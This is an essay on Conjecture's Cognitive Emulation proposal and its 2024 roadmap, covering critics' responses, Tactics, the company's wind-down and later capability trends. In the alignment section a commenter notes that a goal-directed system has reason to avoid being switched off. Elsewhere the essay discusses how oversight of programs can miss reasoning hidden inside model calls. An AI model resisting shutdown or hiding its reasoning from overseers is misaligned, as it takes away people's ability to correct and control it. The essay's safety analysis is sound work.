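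They admitted they were much less sure about the cost than about the arrival of dangerous AI. Their estimate also seems to rest on a misunderstanding. They assumed the work was a branch of neuroscience, and would be slow because the brain is complex and few people understand both brains and large-scale computing, but Conjecture had said it would not copy the brain. A CoEm assembled from ordinary code and existing language models might take much less time, but it would contain much more Magic, so its builders would lose some of the understanding that was supposed to make it safe.

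The commenter was mainly frustrated that the post had no plan for delaying everyone else. They suggested controls on computing power and better safety tests, with state force against rogue projects as a last resort. Leahy partly answered this in later comments on the forum. He called regulation the most likely way to gain significant time and proposed making it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of computing power.

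Another reader thought that Conjecture should have started seven years earlier if it wanted to come within even five years of the best AI. Somebody replied that the public project to sequence the human genome had been running for nearly seven years when a competitor started with a different technology, and the two finished at about the same time. The competitor could also use data that the public project had released, much as Conjecture could use other companies' language models, which strengthens the comparison. But both genome teams knew exactly what they were trying to produce and had methods that already worked on a smaller scale.

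One sceptic doubted that CoEm would be ready before other companies built dangerous AI. The sceptic thought CoEm resembled the hand-built AI of earlier decades, which had achieved little until researchers turned to "Magic", Conjecture's term for opaque computation. Some other system would therefore probably be the first to help greatly with alignment research. The sceptic also thought the gap between a system that useful and a dangerous one was small, so other companies would cross it before CoEm caught up. On this view, researchers should use whichever system arrives first. The sceptic described this estimate of the gap as an intuition. If the gap turned out to be wide, a slower project might still arrive in time to be useful.

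A CoEm would need users even if it arrived in time. Several people asked whether it could compete with ordinary AI, and whether the plan would work only if governments banned the alternative. One reader recommended studying how companies decide what to release. Microsoft had just released a chatbot with access to its search engine to millions of people, and Conjecture could ask the product managers involved what would have persuaded them to choose a CoEm instead. This suggestion was among the most practical in the thread and did not require Conjecture to reveal anything.

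### Secrecy and the race

One reader asked why Conjecture would not want everyone to have its methods if they were for controlling powerful AI. The company had partly answered this in 2022, when Leahy told LessWrong readers that some interpretability work would almost certainly have dangerous uses. Someone who understands how a network works may also see how to train it more efficiently. CoEm could have dangerous uses too, since a method for assembling capable systems from parts would be valuable to a company with no interest in limiting what its systems can do.

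Because of this secrecy, however, other safety researchers could not build on the work, and nobody outside Conjecture could check whether the promised limits were real. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* acknowledged that some answers might be too dangerous to publish but expressed hope that others were not. For instance, a list of past systems that Conjecture admired would have revealed little.

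Leahy's interview with the Future of Life Institute, published on 13 April, made the question more pressing. He imagined CoEms doing science or running a company. He warned that making a CoEm superhuman would be fatal, and said that a CoEm's safety depended on a responsible user following an exact protocol. He also assumed that nobody would steal the system. He spoke of working so closely with politicians and intelligence services that Conjecture would "fuse with one or more national governments".

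*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* called the research interesting but expressed discomfort with Conjecture's plan for using it. According to the post, a locked-up CoEm would look much the same from outside as a locked-up black box, and the public would have to take Conjecture's word for the difference. Merely learning that such a design worked might lead other companies to copy it without the precautions. The post also argued that Conjecture would be presenting itself as the good guys with the good AI, as OpenAI and others had done before. Its closing question was whether CoEm was a safer kind of AI or "just another horse entering the race".

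Unlike a black box, the design has parts and a record of Magic that Conjecture could let independent inspectors examine without publishing them, but the company did not propose this in its February post. It was inconsistent about whether it was in the race to AGI. In the post it called CoEm a slower path "to get to AGI", whereas Leahy later wrote that CoEm was not an agenda for building AGI but for "bounding ourselves below that".

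### The June 2023 critique

On 12 June 2023 the anonymous critics who had reported the departure of Conjecture's interpretability researchers published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They thought the company had grown too fast, before showing promising research results, and that its size would make it harder to change direction again. They saw no clear plan for balancing profit against safety. They also said that Conjecture engaged too little with other safety researchers and often failed to address the main point of a criticism. The missing follow-up post on CoEm fits that complaint, though it is only one case.

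In the discussion that followed, the critics said they would not recommend working at Conjecture until it dealt with their main concerns. They made an exception for a few people who were excited by CoEm, could work with little mentoring and were confident they could resist any pressure to make AI more capable. They had sent Conjecture a draft in advance and published its response with the critique. Four days later, Conjecture posted a standing offer to debate AI in public.

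## What Conjecture built afterwards and how the proposal has fared

In July 2023 Conjecture published *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* on its website, aimed partly at businesses that might want to use CoEm. It describes a risky "default" path in which a company trains the most intelligent and general model it can, lets it act on its own and gives it open access to tools. Conjecture proposed instead to train models for specific, predictable tasks, assemble systems component by component, and use language models sparingly.

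The company also ruled out "end-to-end" training, in which a single network learns to go straight from input to final action. An online shop that handled refunds this way would train one network to turn emails into payments, with no form or rule in between that an employee could read.

Conjecture said that, to its knowledge, CoEm was the only AI architecture that limited what a system could do and made it reason in ways people could understand. If the work went well, users would have "guarantees about what the system will do". But Conjecture also described a larger system that, with a person involved, could reliably build a component for any task at human level. Each component might be narrow, but a system that can build whichever one is needed is very general, and Conjecture did not explain what would limit that larger system.

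### The 2024 roadmap

Seventeen months later, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) recast the plan as software engineering. Its goal was "cognitive software" that does the kind of job a manager could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern.

Leahy and Alfour's main complaint about existing AI was that nobody can test it in pieces. They retold a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, whose code was so tangled that engineers had to run millions of tests after changing a single line. Those engineers could at least test one part of the code by itself, which nobody knows how to do with a neural network. The two also thought AI lacked a safeguard found in other kinds of engineering, where people who build beyond their understanding usually find out quickly because things break. AI companies can keep making systems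 more capable by adding data and computing power, without learning how those systems work.

The roadmap has five phases. The last is CoEm, which in 2023 was the name of the whole plan, though Conjecture said it had already done some work on this phase.

### Tactics

The first phase was practical. Conjecture's researchers had found that databases, log-ins and servers held them up more than any shortage of ideas, so the company built Tactics, an online platform that takes care of such things. A tactic is a short program that can send requests to a language model and use the replies. Leahy and Alfour gave a complete example:

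```
selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")
```

This line sends the request in quotation marks to a language model and stores the reply as `selected_animal` for other code to use. Anyone reading the program can see both the request and where the reply goes. In the 2023 post's terms, `$do` marks the Magic, much as `unsafe` marks risky code in Rust.

The program contains no list of mammals, no definition of "fluffy" and no method of choosing at random, so everything that determines the answer is inside the model. If the reply is "alpaca", the programmer can't tell which animals the model passed over, or whether it would pick an alpaca nine times out of ten. A more careful programmer could ask the model once for a list of 50 fluffy mammals, check the list, and have ordinary code pick one at random. Each animal would then have a 2 per cent chance of being picked, and the only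 Magic left would be in a list that a person had read. Leahy and Alfour advertised Tactics with the first version and did not propose any rule that would push programmers towards the second.

The second phase was to improve CTAC, the language in which people write tactics. Leahy and Alfour argued that programming language design, a mature field, already studies how to tell a computer what you want and get it. Their inspiration was Ltac, a language for the theorem prover Coq. Ltac's "try" command attempts a step in a proof and undoes any changes if the step fails. They wanted similar commands for language models, including one that would check a program's recent steps and, if something had gone wrong, pause the program for a person to review. They called CTAC an early proof of concept.

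Undoing a step is easier in a proof than in a business, because a failed proof step affects nothing outside the computer. Restoring the program's memory can't undo an email that a tactic has already sent to a customer.

### From small programs to large systems

The third phase, "horizontal scaling", meant covering more tasks of about the same difficulty. Leahy and Alfour's example was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. Later programs can reuse earlier ones, so the system stores what it learns in code that people can read instead of in a network's weights. Leahy and Alfour admitted that a similar system with control of a real computer's keyboard and mouse would be "quite unsafe" by default. But they thought it could be limited with little effort, since people could review each program before it ran, watch it running, and study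 the record afterwards.

Voyager also showed what could go wrong. It gave some programs sensible names, such as "mineCoalOre", but it also wrote "mineFiveCoalOresV2", where a good programmer would have written one program for mining any amount of ore. In 2023, readers had doubted that understandable parts would add up to an understandable system. Leahy and Alfour now agreed that piling up simple features almost always makes the whole complicated, and called this the key problem of the phase.

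One remedy they suggested was to revive and improve cyclomatic complexity, an old measure that counts the independent routes through a program. A program without branches scores 1, and each yes-or-no decision adds 1. The measure suits Voyager, whose programs spell out what to do in the game, much better than it suits tactics, where most of the complexity can be inside the model. The fluffy mammal program scores 1, and so would a single line asking a model to plan a company's next five years. An overseer could read both at a glance but would learn almost nothing from the second about how the model would reach its answer.

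Conjecture had also built "neural debuggers", which examine a network's internal activity to help find out why a request went wrong, so some work close to interpretability had continued there.

The fourth phase, "vertical scaling", was about harder tasks. Some abilities, such as a writing style or judgements that must be made quickly, don't fit well into short programs. Developers usually add these by training a model on more data and checking whether its scores go up. Leahy and Alfour wanted to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check how this affected everything else it did, and reverse the change if it had unintended effects.

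This would still leave all the knowledge that an existing model contains, and they wrote that reverse engineering it "seems hopeless", a blunter judgement on interpretability than anything in the 2023 post. Their speculative alternative was an "Empty Language Model", trained on patterns but not on facts. Builders would add only the facts an application needed, and would know where each had come from. If this worked, a model that had learned only about orders and deliveries could not tell a customer how to make a weapon, however the customer asked.

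Patterns and facts may be hard to separate, though. Understanding "the cake tin came on Monday and the party was on Saturday" requires knowing what people do at parties, and it is hard to imagine a text that teaches English without teaching such facts. Removing facts afterwards is also difficult. One reader of the roadmap had recently tried to remove information about who Michael Jordan was from a small model, and had "almost" succeeded.

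Leahy told a commenter that Conjecture had neither the computing power nor the staff even to begin training an Empty Language Model. The commenter replied that a doctoral student with two graphics processors might make some progress. The company instead worked on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Leahy and Alfour reported "significant progress" but gave no results.

The fifth phase, CoEm itself, would consist of programs that solve problems by human methods. One major milestone would be to write down the techniques that mathematicians pass on mostly by word of mouth, clearly enough for software to reuse them. Leahy and Alfour said they had a lot to say about what human cognition is and how to achieve it, but that it would "have to wait for another day". In the discussion on LessWrong, Leahy said he was most confident in the first three phases.

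### What remained of the 2023 plan

| Element in 2023 | Its place in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Human-like reasoning without copying the brain | Postponed to the last phase, with no method |
| As little Magic as possible, and a record of it | Developed furthest: programs show each request to a model, and builders would eventually track what the model had learned |
| Abilities that builders can predict and limit | Still an aim, with tools for inspecting programs but no way to work out a limit for a whole system |
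| Roughly human ability | Still a reason for using human methods, but without the test of replacing people with CoEms |
| Corrigibility | People review, pause and correct programs; nothing about emotions or desires |

Neither the 2023 introduction nor the roadmap reports a test of whether builders could limit a system's abilities in advance. Conjecture could have run an inexpensive first test by building a modest system out of tactics, publishing a list of tasks it would be unable to do, and offering outsiders a prize for getting it to do one.

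Leahy's comments on the roadmap suggest that a general method was a long way off. He said that computer science has no theory for predicting whether a given set of programming tools and neural networks can solve a given task. He expected developing one to take at least as long as solving P versus NP, one of the field's most famous open problems. Until then, engineers would have to use as much ordinary code as possible and tightly restrict the neural networks. That is sensible advice, but it falls well short of the 2023 plan's "core hope" of predicting a system's limits.

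The purpose of the plan had also changed. In 2023 Leahy and Alfour hoped that CoEms would speed up alignment research enough to end the acute risk period. In the roadmap they assumed that humanity would choose not to go straight for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the non-profit campaign group ControlAI, for the political side. CoEm would then supply the economic benefits of AI in a world that had already dealt with the greatest danger. This makes the schedule much less demanding, but only if governments act first.

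### The missing alignment section

One LessWrong reader summarised the five phases, to Leahy's satisfaction, and then wrote that "the alignment section of this is missing". The reader listed standard problems that the roadmap did not discuss, such as that a system's goals may change as it reflects on them, and that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The reader could see why Conjecture might want to build tools first and develop the theory with experience, but thought it "risky to do the hard part last".

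Leahy gave two answers. He said CoEm would make these problems irrelevant, because builders who were unsure how a system would behave could build one they were sure of instead. He also suggested, more speculatively by his own account, that the problems would disappear as people understood AI better. He thought that talk of agents and goals was a sign that people did not know how a system works. Someone who understood cell biology well enough to construct a living thing from scratch would not need psychology to predict its behavior.

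The reader replied that a rough theory can be incomplete without being confused. Engineers still rely on Newton's physics even though it leaves things out, whereas doctors were right to abandon the theory of the four humours. The reader thought describing a system by its goals was more like Newton's physics. For example, Deep Blue's designers could read every line of its code, but the easiest way to predict the result of a game against an amateur was still to assume it was trying to win and was good at it.

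Leahy's first answer doesn't depend on this dispute, but it does require builders to show restraint. The same reader pointed out that developers often make a system more capable by making it harder to understand, and that this could happen with CoEm too. Leahy replied that anyone who did so would no longer be following the plan, then conceded that this was "not an interesting statement". He said the choice was political and so a matter for governance. The reader thought governance was a bad thing to rely on here, because the line between understandable and obscure systems is fuzzy and companies have a huge incentive to cross it.

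Another commenter liked the Voyager section and thought that AI agents that write their plans as readable code might be the best chance of survival. But the commenter thought the later phases looked slow, and feared that talented people would follow Leahy instead of working on the AGI that other companies were likely to build. Leahy agreed that the situation was bad and said he did not think humanity was "going to make it". He described CoEm as a "grubby engineering compromise" that met the minimum standard for doing science, and said he would have chosen a very different plan if he had an unlimited budget and 200 years.

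Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said the essay had "lost the plot". He had valued Conjecture's focus on the danger that AI might kill everyone, but much of the essay seemed to him a rant against AI-generated art. Leahy answered that he had written at length about extinction elsewhere, and that the roadmap dealt with complexity, the technical root of that risk. He argued that having simple designs for superintelligence that people fully understood and could predict would effectively solve the technical part of the risk. That is plausible, but the roadmap gives no reason to think such designs exist.

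### The end of the company

Conjecture published two Tactics tutorials later that December, one for a simple web app and one for a text-based game. In April 2025, these tutorials and the roadmap were still the latest articles listed on its website. That August, the product page still described Tactics as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation", and Conjecture was looking for new partners and offering to automate work for selected businesses.

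In March 2026 Leahy, who had led Conjecture since its foundation, announced that the company was winding down, which ended CoEm as a company project. He became US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, to prevent human extinction. His new job follows from a view he gave LessWrong readers in 2024, that all the technical alignment research in the world would be irrelevant if nothing stopped reckless companies.

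### Competition with ordinary AI

Ordinary AI became far more capable before CoEm was ready, as readers had warned in 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a competitor that arrives a year late faces models with a time horizon about ten times as long (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

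This weakens a commercial argument for Tactics that was unrelated to safety. When models tended to lose track during long tasks, customers had a good reason to break work into small requests. Now a customer can give a model a software task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, in a single request, and it will succeed about half the time.

Tactics would have benefited from better models too, because it let users switch between suppliers. But as models improved, a single `$do` could have done more of the work out of view. Customers who wanted to keep the reasoning visible would have had to keep splitting up jobs that a model could do whole, and pay programmers for the extra work.

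METR's figures don't show whether the models are safe. A model gets the same credit for finishing a task whether or not its user would have approved of its methods. The figures also don't show how big the gap is between a useful model and a dangerous one, which the sceptics of 2023 had guessed was small. Some customers may care more about the worst case than about the longest task a model can finish. A shop with thousands of refund requests has little use for a model that can work alone for three days, but it would probably pay for an assurance that the model can't lose more than £5,000 on any one request.
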